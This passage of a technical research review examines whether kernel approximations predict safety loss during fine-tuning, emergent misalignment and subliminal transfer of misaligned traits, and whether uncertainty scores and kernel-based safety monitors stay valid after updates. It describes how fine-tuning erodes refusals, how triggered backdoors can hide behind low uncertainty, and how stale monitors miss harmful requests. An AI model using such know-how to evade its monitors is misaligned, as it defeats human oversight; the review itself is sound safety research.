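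They also computed an overlap score, which measures how far each run's weight changes lie along the directions with high Fisher curvature. With full fine-tuning, the score separated most of the datasets that damaged safety from the benign ones, though it missed the 100 selected instructions. With LoRA, the separation was not clear.

The evidence for the three conditions is weaker. The eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix fell off sharply, as low-rank sensitivity requires. But Springer and colleagues estimated this matrix from 100 safe answers, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 nonzero eigenvalues in any model. They did not measure curvature coupling or test whether the loss grew with t⁴. The overlap score uses only the final weight change, so it can't show whether the weights followed a straight or curved path.

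### Which curvature the kernel picture includes

Springer and colleagues' argument might seem to refute the kernel view, because the kernel describes straight-line behaviour and the damage comes from curvature. But the loss of a linearized model is curved too. For a training example with one output f, let g be the slope of the loss with respect to f, and ℓ″ its second derivative. By the chain rule, the example contributes

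H = ℓ″ · ∇f ∇fᵀ + g · ∇²f

The term ℓ″ · ∇f ∇fᵀ comes from the curvature of the loss function, and a linearized model has the same term at the starting weights. The term g · ∇²f comes from the network's second derivatives, which are zero in a linearized model, so it is the only term the kernel picture leaves out.

Either term can bend a training path towards safety-sensitive weights. For example, a model might have an ordinary weight c and a safety weight s, both starting at 0, with refusals depending only on s. Its outputs on two training examples are 2c + s and c − s, and both should equal 1. Under squared loss, the examples at first push s equally hard in opposite directions, so only c moves. As c rises, the error on the first example shrinks faster, so the second example's push on s becomes stronger. Early in training, s is about −1.5t² at time t, and it ends at −1/3.

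This model is linear in its weights, so its kernel never changes. The kernel regression formula gives the final value of −1/3 before training begins. If the safety loss is proportional to s², it grows with t⁴, as Springer and colleagues describe, but a fixed kernel still predicts it exactly.

The next case replaces both examples with a single one whose output is c(1 + s) and whose correct answer is again 1. The slope with respect to s is c, which starts at 0, so the kernel between this example and the refusal output is also 0 at the start. A fixed kernel therefore predicts that s will never move, but s grows by about t²/2 at first and ends at 0.27, because increasing c makes the output depend on s. The safety loss again grows with t⁴ at first. A developer who recomputed the kernel after a few steps would find that it had become positive and could anticipate the safety loss.

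We therefore can't tell from the fourth-power law whether a fixed kernel is enough. That depends on which of the two curvature terms is larger in the safety-sensitive directions, and Springer and colleagues do not separate them.

There is some reason to expect the network term to matter when training overrides a strong refusal. With cross-entropy and two possible tokens, let r be the probability of the correct token. The slope g has size 1 − r, and ℓ″ is r(1 − r). When r is 99%, both are about 0.01. When r is 1%, g has size 0.99 but ℓ″ is still about 0.01, so the network's second derivatives get 100 times as much weight as the linearized model's term. The sizes of the terms also depend on ∇f and ∇²f, but this is another case where a large starting error makes a fixed kernel less reliable.

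The test needs only the vector Hv, which automatic differentiation can calculate with about as much compute as a few gradients. A similar calculation gives the linearized model's share of that vector. Springer and colleagues say that calculating the curvature takes too much compute, which is true of the full matrix but not of Hv.

### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a hard test for a fixed kernel because the harmful behaviour appears on prompts with little obvious connection to the fine-tuning data. A fixed kernel could still predict it if the model already represented those prompts as similar to the fine-tuning data before fine-tuning began.

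Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found signs of such a connection. They used LoRA to fine-tune versions of Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice or insecure code, then rated the harmlessness of the models' answers to hundreds of other questions. A linear regression on the activations that each question had produced before fine-tuning explained 22% to 52% of the variation in these ratings on held-out questions. Its typical error was 16 to 21 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 24 to 27 for guessing the average.

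This shows that the features a model already has partly determine where it will become misaligned. However, the researchers fitted the regression to ratings collected after fine-tuning, so it is not a forecast from the kernel. Some of its accuracy may also come from detecting questions that tend to get harmful answers from any model.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how fine-tuning changed the activations at the last token of each prompt. The changes on training prompts and on unrelated test prompts had similar directions. Using 128 directions from the training prompts, they reconstructed the changes on test prompts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9. In a middle layer, test prompts that overlapped more with the training prompts before fine-tuning also changed in more similar ways. A kernel would produce this pattern. But the activations moved during fine-tuning, and nobody has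 calculated how much this changed the kernel.

A kernel from before fine-tuning would be of little use if misalignment came from a sudden reorganisation of features. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that misalignment appeared together with a sharp turn in the direction of the LoRA weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce this result in Qwen2.5-14B by alternating between risky and safe financial advice. At each step, they compared the direction of the weight change over the previous five steps with its direction over the next five. They found one sharp turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and it did not recur when they made the model misaligned again.

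This is evidence against a reliable link between misalignment and abrupt turns in the LoRA weights. It is weaker evidence about features, which Rao and colleagues did not track, and it comes from a single model. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest a gradual process, since misalignment generally increased as the training loss fell. Changing the learning-rate schedule made little difference. On their larger question sets, no run was more than about four points less misaligned than a run with a higher training loss.

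Rao and colleagues also found that the speed of recovery can be misleading when safe and risky answers differ in length. At first, 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove most of the misalignment and make the model hard to misalign again, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the lengths were similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. Some of the fast reversals that Huang and colleagues observed might have a similar cause, because their safe and unsafe answers came from different sources.

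### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that one language model can pass a trait to another through seemingly unrelated data. For example, a "teacher" model made to favour cats writes sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers starts to favour cats too. Misaligned behaviour can spread in the same way. Removing harmful text from the training data would not prevent this, because the numbers contain none.

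Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the effect using first-order approximations. It assumes that the student and teacher start from the same weights and that the teacher has moved from them by a small amount δ.

1. On any input u, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ∇f(u) · δ.
2. Under squared loss, one step of training the student to match the teacher moves its weights by η · (∇f(u) · δ) · ∇f(u).
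3. The inner product of this movement with δ is η · (∇f(u) · δ)². As a square, it cannot be negative.

If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, δ points in a direction that lowers the loss for that trait. To first order, the student's step therefore cannot raise that loss for any input u.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, express the same result with kernels. If the teacher learned from one example x, its output on another input u changed in proportion to K(u, x). Training the student on the teacher's output for u then changes the student's output on x by a further factor of K(x, u). The product, K(x, u)², is positive even when K(x, u) is negative, so the student's output on x moves in the same direction as the teacher's.

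The theorem covers only a first training step. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that a larger change in the teacher gives the student a clearer signal at first, but can reduce the share of the change that the student recovers over many steps. Li and colleagues find that the exact square also disappears when the teacher trains for many steps, because the teacher's gradients change and examples interact.

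*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests whether the effect lasts over multiple training steps. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits with ten of its 13 outputs. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the other three outputs on images of random noise, yet it classified 55% of real digits correctly on average (chance is 10%). At 78% of the steps, the gradient for matching the teacher also pointed towards better digit classification, but the average cosine between the two gradients was only 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed that shared component at every step, accuracy fell to 10%, but the student learned to match the teacher just as well.

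A tiny similarity can therefore have a large effect if it persists. One shortcut for computing a kernel, randomly projecting gradients to 10,000 numbers, introduces errors of about 0.01, which is larger than the cosine at which the digits were transmitted. Kitkana and Arora calculated the gradients at the student's current weights, so their result supports a kernel recomputed during training but does not show that the starting kernel would have predicted the outcome.

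The theorem explains subliminal learning in language models less well. It assumes plain gradient descent and does not restrict which weights are trained. But *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer with full fine-tuning in any of three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Plain stochastic gradient descent also failed to transfer the trait, even at a similarly low training loss, whereas LoRA with Adam transferred it reliably. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) also found no transfer with full fine-tuning, and found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks.

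These results are consistent with the theorem, which rules out a harmful first-order effect on the trait but allows a negligible benefit. However, they suggest that something else produces most of the transfer in language models. If LoRA at ordinary ranks had nearly the same kernel as full fine-tuning, a kernel explanation would also predict more similar results for the two. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites another exception, in which ordinary prose transmitted a trait between models with different architectures. The theorem cannot apply there because the models do not share starting weights, though prose may also reveal a trait more openly than numbers do.

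### Observations that would separate the views

A sudden fall in refusals, growth with t⁴ and rapid relearning can all occur whether or not the kernel changes. The most direct test would be to train a model and its linearized version on the same data, then compare their logits on individual harmful requests. Logits are better than refusal rates because a refusal rate can stay near 100% while the logits change a lot. The table lists this test and three others.

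| Measurement | Result if the starting kernel is enough | Result if the kernel must be recomputed |
|---|---|---|
| Logits on harmful requests in the real and linearized models | Both models lose the same refusals at about the same time | The real model loses refusals that the linearized one keeps, or the reverse |
| Component of Hv along safety-sensitive directions | Comes mostly from the curvature of the loss function | Comes mostly from the network's second derivatives |
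| Kernel entries between training examples and harmful requests | Keep their signs and approximate sizes | Change sign or grow from near zero |
| Relearning after reversed safety training | The starting kernel predicts the faster relearning once the current output probabilities are known | Only a kernel computed after the reversal predicts it |

Researchers should also test whether a freshly computed kernel predicts how the logits on harmful requests change over the next few training steps, using the actual optimizer and learning rate. If it does not, the steps are too large or the kernel is wrong for the optimizer, and recomputing the kernel more often will not help.

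## Whether uncertainty scores stay valid after fine-tuning

A developer can use a kernel to estimate a model's epistemic uncertainty, which is how far its answer might change with more training data. High uncertainty is a reason to pass the question to a person. The estimate depends on how similar the new input is to the training inputs, so it can become wrong when fine-tuning changes those similarities.

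### From a kernel to a variance

Many settings of a network's weights can fit the same training data. They agree on the training inputs but may disagree elsewhere, and the size of the disagreement is a measure of epistemic uncertainty. For a linearized model, it follows from a short calculation:

1. Before looking at the data, treat the distance of each weight from its starting value as an independent Gaussian random number with mean zero and variance s². This is the prior.
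2. The change in the output is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it is Gaussian too. Its variance on an input x is s²K(x, x), and its covariance between x and x′ is s²K(x, x′). A model whose outputs on any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian is a Gaussian process.
3. Fix the outputs on the training inputs X at their known values. This removes the part of the variance on x that those outputs determine.

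What remains is

variance of f(x) = s² · [K(x, x) − K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ · K(X, x)]

If the training answers are noisy, the developer adds the noise variance, divided by s², to the diagonal of K(X, X).

Suppose s² is 1, there is one noiseless training input u, and each input has a kernel value of 1 with itself. If the kernel between u and a test input x is 0.9, the variance on x is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. If fine-tuning lowers the kernel value to 0.5, the variance becomes 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. A developer who keeps using the old kernel understates the variance by a factor of about four and the standard deviation by a factor of about two.

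The usual measures of kernel drift can easily miss this. The cosine between the two kernels in this example is 0.96, within the range that Kowsher and Chen measured in their fine-tuning runs. If the kernel value instead falls from 0.99 to 0.9, the cosine is 0.999 but the variance rises from 0.02 to 0.19. When a test input closely resembles the training data, the variance is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in the kernel can cause a large error in the variance.

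### Scores from before and after an update

One way to use this formula with a fine-tuned model is to linearize around the fine-tuned weights and compute a new kernel, which reflects any features that fine-tuning has created or changed. The linear approximation then has to hold only near the final weights, not along the whole path from the pretrained model. The very large divergences that Nguyen and colleagues found after supervised fine-tuning are therefore not evidence against a score computed from the new kernel.

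The alternative is to keep a kernel from before the update, but those divergences are a good reason to distrust it. The old uncertainty score also leaves out the new training examples, so it tends to be too high on inputs that resemble them. This error can partly cancel the one from the outdated kernel, so the average score may look reasonable while the scores for individual inputs are badly wrong.

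Developers should also avoid combining quantities computed before and after fine-tuning. Many methods store a covariance matrix for the weights and multiply it by the gradient for each new input. Suppose the only training input had the gradient (1, 0) before fine-tuning and (0, 1) afterwards. The old covariance has no variance in the first direction and full variance in the second, so combining it with the new gradient gives the training input the maximum uncertainty of 1 instead of 0. This can happen even if the kernel stays the same, because rotating every gradient in the same way doesn't change the kernel.

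### The Laplace approximation for LoRA

The Laplace approximation applies the same idea to a network after ordinary training. It treats the weights as Gaussian around their final values, with covariance

Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

where F is the Fisher information matrix on the training data, I is the identity matrix and λ is one over the prior variance. Linearizing at the final weights then gives an output variance of ∇f(x) · Σ∇f(x). For classification, the developer draws random logits with this variance, converts each draw into probabilities and averages them. If one of two answers leads by 3 logits, its probability is 95%. If that lead has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability is about 80%. The model still prefers the same answer but is less confident in it.

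Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) applied this to LoRA in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*. At rank 8, the seven-billion-weight Llama 2 has about six million LoRA weights, so F would have 36 trillion entries. They made F manageable by ignoring interactions between layers and approximating each layer's part with two smaller matrices, one of which they compressed further.

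They fine-tuned the model on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and computed a new covariance at the current weights every 1,000 steps. Their main measure was expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The table shows this error in percentage points on two sizes of Winogrande, a set of commonsense questions with two possible answers. With a validation set, they could also try temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number chosen on held-out questions.

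| Method | Small, no validation set | Small, validation set | Medium, no validation set | Medium, validation set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 31.2 | 30.8 | 23.0 | 24.9 |
| Ensemble of three LoRA models | 24.7 | not tested | 17.9 | not tested |
| Temperature scaling | not applicable | 12.8 | not applicable | 6.3 |
| Laplace, output layer only | 22.8 | 11.6 | 22.6 | 3.8 |
| Laplace, all LoRA weights | 2.1 | 7.8 | 7.4 | 4.8 |

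Without a validation set, using all the LoRA weights worked far better than using only those in the output layer. Adding a validation set removed most of the difference, and on the medium dataset the output layer alone did slightly better. The validation set mainly helps to choose the prior variance, so the output layer's poor results without it probably came largely from a badly chosen prior variance rather than from missing information.

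The prior strongly affects the Laplace variance because a classifier's confident answers add very little to F. With two possible answers, a training example's contribution is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives to one of them. In the earlier example with a kernel value of 0.9, a training answer at p = 0.5 lowers the variance on the test input from 1 to 0.84, while one at p = 0.99 lowers it only to 0.992. If fine-tuning makes a model nearly certain of every training answer, the Laplace variance stays close to the prior variance that the developer chose.

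Yang and colleagues also note that the linearized model usually predicts better than the real network does with randomly drawn weights. If the network were linear over the range of those draws, the two would agree. The score is therefore useful in practice but does not accurately describe all the networks that could fit the data.

### Newer tests on language models

*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compared Laplace with several newer methods on Qwen3 models, including text models with up to 14 billion weights. Some of the newer methods learn a distribution over the LoRA weights during fine-tuning instead of computing one afterwards. On OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, simple temperature scaling was competitive with two of the leading methods at every model size. On Winogrande, the uncertainty methods helped when there was little training data,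 but with more data all methods performed about equally well.

Many of the usual tests involve very little learning. Fine-tuning raised accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge, but from 38.7% to 84.2% on a task about logic circuits. The kernel probably changes least on tasks like ARC-Challenge, so good calibration on them is weak evidence that an uncertainty score would stay valid after a larger update.

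Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace was inconsistent across datasets and that its memory use grew much faster with model size than that of the other methods. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) also points out that Laplace needs a backward pass through the model for each new input.

Recomputing the covariance is much less demanding. In timing tests by Yang and colleagues, computing it ten times added about 2% to 14% to the length of a fine-tuning run, with each computation taking roughly 16 seconds to two minutes. A developer who still has the training data therefore has little reason to keep an old covariance. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model without its training data can't recompute the covariance, and may be tempted to use one supplied with an earlier version of the model.

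### Sampling instead of building the kernel

*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2025) computes an uncertainty score without building the kernel or the covariance. The method makes several copies of the linearized network, adds Gaussian noise to the weights of each, and trains every copy on the original data. The score is the variance of the copies' predictions.

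This works because gradient descent on a linear model changes the weights only in directions that affect the training outputs. Suppose the training input has the gradient (1, 0) and the test input has (0.9, 0.436), so the kernel between them is 0.9. Each copy starts with random noise in both directions. Training removes the noise in the first direction, because it causes errors on the training input, but leaves the noise in the second. The variance on the test input is then 0.436² = 0.19, as in the formula.

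The proof requires the gradients of the training outputs to be linearly independent, which is plausible if the network has many more weights than training outputs. It also requires a loss such as squared error and does not cover cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models. Wilson and colleagues report that the method still works well with cross-entropy in their image tests.

They compared it with a deep ensemble, a set of networks trained separately from different random weights. On one small regression task, their method took 0.15 seconds and the ensemble 102. On FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, their method was better than the ensemble at detecting images that came from a different dataset, scoring 0.904 against 0.876, where 0.5 is chance. Their 2025 tests did not include language models.

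### Whether the last layer is enough

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, notes that most practical versions of the Laplace approximation cover only the last layer. They replace the full kernel with the last-layer kernel, the inner product of two inputs' final features. This leaves out uncertainty about the weights that produce those features.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the omission matters by using the sampling method to compare linearization in all the weights with linearization in the last layer alone. One test used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019 with 124 million weights, to classify film reviews from IMDB as positive or negative. The score is the probability that a misclassified review has a higher variance than a correctly classified one.

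| Linearization | Score | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.842 | 2.55 hours | 71 GB |
| Last layer | 0.823 | 0.26 hours | 21 GB |

The difference in score was not statistically significant, but with only five runs of each method, the full linearization could plausibly have an advantage of up to about 0.05. The two methods also gave similar results on regression and image tasks.

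Wilson and colleagues conclude that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. Their GPT-2 test only weakly supports such a general claim. They say they fine-tuned a classification head, a new output layer on top of the pretrained model, but it is unclear whether they also trained the layers below. If they did not, fine-tuning could only have changed how the model uses its features. Even if they did, both methods linearize around the same trained network, so neither can represent the quite different features that another training run might have learned.

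The members of a deep ensemble can learn different features, which makes ensembles a better test of the claim. The 2026 paper describes ensembles as the strongest method on images, but its results are mixed. When the uncertainty score was mutual information, which measures disagreement between predictions, an ensemble of ResNets (a common type of image network) recognised unfamiliar images better than either linearization in all five comparisons that included one. For networks trained on photographs of house numbers, the ensemble scored 0.957, the full linearization 0.935 and the last-layer linearization 0.906. But when the uncertainty score was variance and the task was to find misclassified CIFAR-100 photographs, the last-layer linearization scored 0.826 and the ensemble 0.783.

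This suggests that uncertainty about features matters more for unfamiliar inputs than for ordinary mistakes. However, ensembles are not always the best comparison for language models, because LoRA models that start from the same pretrained weights share most of their features. On a materials-science task, Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026) found in *BaLoRA* that their single-model method tracked errors better than a LoRA ensemble did.

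The theory in the 2026 paper also provides little information about learned features. It shows that a random network's full kernel fits the training data better than its last-layer kernel only when the examples far outnumber the units in each layer. But the theorem assumes that the training answers are random noise unrelated to the inputs, so no feature could help predict them. The paper's link to trained networks relies on a result for learning steps too small to change the spread of the kernel's eigenvalues.

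In *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) claim the opposite, that last-layer methods underestimate epistemic uncertainty because they ignore the earlier layers. The full kernel is the last-layer kernel plus a contribution from the earlier layers. Their method estimates this contribution by predicting the earlier layers' gradients from the last layer's features, then adds it to the last-layer kernel. They prove that the resulting variance is never lower than the last-layer variance.

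But a higher variance isn't necessarily more accurate. Doubling the prior variance would also raise every score. *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification* (2026) shows that the Laplace variance under the NTK is always at least as large as an approximation to the variance of a wide ensemble. If the last layer's scores were only too low by a constant factor, a validation set could be used to correct them.

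The experiments by Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues are stronger evidence than the theorem. In one test, they trained networks on red wines and used the variance to recognise white wines. Their method scored 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the last layer alone. Multiplying all the last-layer scores by the same number would not change their ranking of the wines, so the earlier layers must have added some useful information. On CIFAR-10, their method reduced the calibration error from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points. They did not test language models.

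The best choice of layer probably depends on what the score is for. The last layer seems adequate for ranking likely mistakes on familiar tasks, and it is much easier to recompute after each update. The evidence that earlier layers help is stronger for unfamiliar inputs. Like ordinary last-layer methods, the method of Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues gives two inputs the same variance if their final features are identical. If fine-tuning removes the difference between a harmful request and a harmless one from those features, neither method can recover it.

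### Confident errors and unfamiliar inputs

The variance formula contains the training inputs but not their answers. With squared loss and the same kernel, a thousand false answers therefore reduce the variance exactly as much as a thousand true ones for the same inputs. The Laplace approximation does not solve this problem, because its Fisher matrix uses the model's own probabilities instead of the correct answers. If an attacker trains a model to give harmful answers whenever a trigger appears, the model can have low epistemic uncertainty about those answers because it has seen many similar examples.

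A low score therefore means that the training data largely determine the answer, not that the answer is true or safe. The scores are more useful for errors caused by too little data. In the GPT-2 test, a misclassified review had the higher variance in about five out of six pairs. The scores would help a developer decide which answers to check first, but they would miss many errors.

Fine-tuning can also make a model more confident without making it much more accurate. On MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, Samplawski and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA training raised accuracy only from 50.2% to 51.3%. The typical probability the model gave to the correct answer fell from about 17% to 0.9%, because it became far more confident in its wrong answers. Temperature scaling can reduce this overconfidence, but it needs a new validation set after every update that changes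 the model's confidence.

Unfamiliar inputs are a harder test. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on OpenBookQA and then tested it on questions about law. The Laplace approximation reduced the calibration error from 35.2 to 24.7 percentage points, but the model was right only 37.3% of the time. If it was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence was still about 62%.

*Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) reports results that show a similar problem with C-LoRA, another uncertainty method, on Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights. Its calibration error was 6.5 percentage points on OpenBookQA but 26.5 on chemistry questions and 30.3 on physics questions. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) also warns that methods that adjust a model's confidence after training often work less well when the inputs change.

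The methods do react to some unfamiliar inputs. When Samplawski and colleagues added heavy noise to medical images, a model fine-tuned with ordinary LoRA stayed confident in its wrong answers. Laplace and several other methods made it much less confident in them, as did temperature scaling. But noise changes an image in an obvious way. A harmful request that closely resembles a harmless training example under the kernel would get a low variance even if the score were freshly computed.

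### Reward models

Uncertainty scores have a natural use in reward models, which are networks that rate responses, usually after training on people's choices between pairs of responses. Developers then train a language model to produce responses with high ratings. If the reward model overrates some unusual kind of response, the language model can learn to produce it. Developers might be able to prevent this by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty from each rating.

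An outdated kernel can change which response ranks higher after this penalty. Suppose response A is rated 2.0 and response B is rated 2.3. A's standard deviation is 0.44 under both the old and new kernels, but B's is 0.44 under the old kernel and 0.87 under the new one. Subtracting one standard deviation gives A a score of 1.56 under both kernels, while B scores 1.86 under the old kernel and 1.43 under the new one. Training with the old kernel would therefore wrongly favour B.

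If the reward model stays fixed while the language model trains, the reward model's kernel does not change. The language model's responses may become less like the reward model's training data, but the developer can calculate their higher variance with the same kernel. If the developer retrains the reward model on new comparisons, the kernel can change and they need to recompute the score. The same applies at every update if the two models share layers.

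For a choice between two responses, the relevant uncertainty is in the difference between their ratings. This has a variance of

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If both variances are 0.75 and the covariance is 0.70, the difference has a variance of only 0.10. The reward model's score for each response may be uncertain even when its ranking of the two is fairly certain. A penalty based on each response's own variance would not account for this.

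Even if the variance is accurate, training that searches for the highest rating will tend to find overrated responses. Suppose 1,000 responses are equally good and their ratings have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.44. The highest-rated response will be overrated by about 1.4 on average, or more than three standard deviations. Yang, Samplawski, Wilson and their colleagues tested language models on classification and question answering, where nothing searches for the model's errors in this way, so their results may overstate how reliable uncertainty scores are for reward models.

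### A test after an update

To find out whether an old score is still valid, a developer needs to separate errors caused by an outdated kernel from errors in the method itself. This could work as follows:

1. Before the update, save the kernel and choose an alarm threshold. Set aside ordinary questions, unfamiliar questions and safety-relevant prompts with known acceptable answers.
2. After the update, score these inputs with the old kernel and with a new one computed at the updated weights. Include the same training examples in both calculations, so that only the kernel differs.
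3. Repeat the update several times with different random seeds and resampled training data, and measure how much the model's logits vary on each input.
4. Compare both scores with this variation and with the updated model's actual errors, separately for each group of inputs.

If only the new score matches the variation, the old kernel is out of date and the developer should replace it. If neither score matches, the linear approximation or the prior is probably wrong, and recomputing the kernel will not help. Both scores might match the variation but miss the errors, which would suggest that the model consistently learned wrong answers from the training data.

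The developer should also check what share of errors still score above the original threshold, since fine-tuning can change the scale of the scores without changing their ranking. Temperature scaling, refitted after fine-tuning, is a useful baseline, because the kernel adds little if temperature scaling finds errors just as well.

A simpler version would need hardly any new training. A researcher could repeat one of the fine-tuning runs by Yang and colleagues and apply the covariance from step 1,000 to the model at step 5,000 to see how quickly this kind of score becomes outdated.

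## Whether kernel-based monitors stay valid after fine-tuning

An uncertainty score can be low for a harmful request that resembles harmless training data. A kernel-based monitor checks for such requests more directly by comparing each input, response or training example with a set of reference examples. It raises an alarm when a score based on these similarities crosses a threshold. Fine-tuning can invalidate the monitor by changing the similarities, or by changing how the model responds to inputs whose scores stay the same.

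### Three kinds of monitor

Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual an input's features are compared with those of ordinary inputs. Let h be the input's last-layer features, and let μ and S be the mean and covariance of these features over the reference inputs. The squared distance is

(h − μ) · S⁻¹(h − μ)

A difference from the mean adds more to the distance in directions where ordinary inputs vary little. Suppose ordinary inputs have two uncorrelated features with mean zero and standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An input at (2, 0) is then at a distance of 1 from the mean, while one at (0, 2) is at a distance of 4. Last-layer variance scores use a similar calculation.

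Gradient similarity flags an example if training on it would move the weights in a similar direction to training on known unsafe examples. The usual measure is the cosine between gradients. If a new example has the gradient (3, 4) and two unsafe examples have the gradients (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the cosines are 0.6 and 1, and their average is 0.8. Methods that screen training data typically use gradients of the loss. These depend on the model's current errors as well as the kernel, so the similarity scores can change even when the kernel does not.

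Attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a behaviour. In kernel regression, K(x, X) · K(X, X)⁻¹ gives the change in the output on x per unit change in each training example's correct answer. Suppose two training examples have a similarity of 0.6 to each other, x has similarities of 0.8 and 0.96 to them, and every input has a similarity of 1 to itself. Their contributions are 0.35 and 0.75, which are less than the raw similarities because the two examples overlap. Influence functions similarly estimate the effect of a small change in an example's weight in the loss. TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes attribution practical for large networks by linearizing the trained model and randomly projecting its gradients.

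| Monitor | What the developer stores | What has to hold after an update |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Mean and covariance of ordinary inputs' features | Ordinary inputs keep similar features |
| Gradient similarity | Gradients of unsafe examples | Gradients keep their directions |
| Attribution | Gradients of training examples and an inverse matrix | Gradients keep their values, and the new training data contributed little to the behaviour |

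Linear probes are closely related to these monitors. A probe multiplies a layer's activations by fixed weights and adds up the results. If the developer trains the probe with the usual penalty on large weights, those weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' activations. The probe's score for an input is then a weighted sum of the input's feature similarities to the training examples, plus a constant.

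### When an old threshold still works

Many of these scores have the form

S(x) = c₁K(x, u₁) + … + c_N K(x, u_N)

where u₁ to u_N are the reference examples and c₁ to c_N are fixed weights. If fine-tuning changes each similarity by at most δ, the score changes by at most

(|c₁| + … + |c_N|) · δ

The monitor's decision on x will stay the same if the old score was further from the threshold than the score can change. For example, a monitor might average the similarities to ten unsafe examples, giving each a weight of 0.1, and raise an alarm above 0.6. The weights add up to 1, so if no similarity changes by more than 0.05, neither does the score. An input that scored 0.72 will then still raise an alarm, but one that scored 0.63 might not.

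Monitors that separate very similar examples are much more fragile. Suppose a harmful and a harmless reference have a similarity of 0.99, and the developer chooses weights that give them scores of +1 and −1. The weights are then 100 and −100, so if an input's similarity to each reference changes by only 0.001, its score can move by 0.2. Even a cosine of 0.999 between the old and new kernels would not rule out such small changes in similarity.

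The condition is stricter than necessary because changes can cancel. In the last example, raising both similarities by the same amount leaves the score unchanged. A developer also cannot measure δ for every possible input, only estimate it from a sample. Even if a monitor's decision stays the same after fine-tuning, it may no longer be correct. If fine-tuning teaches a model to answer a request it used to refuse, a monitor that predicts refusals should change its decision.

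Stored references, like a stored covariance, can cause errors even if the kernel stays the same. If fine-tuning rotates every feature vector by 30° in the same plane, the kernel doesn't change, but the input that produced a stored reference now has a similarity of 0.87 to it instead of 1. Recomputing the references on the updated model restores the old scores.

Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. In the earlier example, this rotation moves the ordinary input at (2, 0) to (1.73, 1), which raises its distance from 1 to about 2.2. If the stored mean and covariance stay fixed, the distance changes by at most the length of the feature movement divided by the smallest standard deviation. Small movements therefore change the distance most in directions where ordinary inputs hardly vary.

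### How refusal features move

Asif and Mohammadi Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured this kind of movement in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. They identified a few directions in the original model's activations associated with refusing. During fine-tuning, they tracked how closely harmful prompts' activations aligned with these directions and how strong the activations were along them. At each checkpoint, they also identified the refusal directions again and measured how far the directions had moved. In the table, attack success is the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response.

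| Checkpoint | Alignment | Strength | Movement of the directions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 400 | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.31 | 41% |

A monitor that flagged prompts with a strength above 0.8 would catch a typical harmful prompt at checkpoint 100 but miss it at checkpoint 400. The lower reading is appropriate if the monitor is meant to predict refusals, because the model refuses less, but it is a failure if the monitor is meant to detect harmful requests, which are as harmful as before.

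The final values match those the paper lists for ReFT, a method that trains small edits to a model's activations without changing its weights. So the table probably describes ReFT rather than ordinary fine-tuning. In a separate experiment with only ten harmful examples, LoRA and ReFT both weakened the refusal features.

A model can stop refusing harmful requests while still representing harmfulness internally. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama model on 100 harmless instructions. They converted the activations at each layer into scores for words typical of refusing and of complying. The scores for refusal words still rose through the middle and late layers, but the scores for compliance words rose more and overtook them. Training on ten safety examples restored the refusals. A monitor retrained on the fine-tuned model's activations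 could therefore probably still recognise harmful requests.

### Old probes on updated models

No one appears to have directly tested whether Mahalanobis distances, gradient similarities or attributions computed before a large language model is fine-tuned stay valid afterwards. The closest evidence, from linear probes, is mixed.

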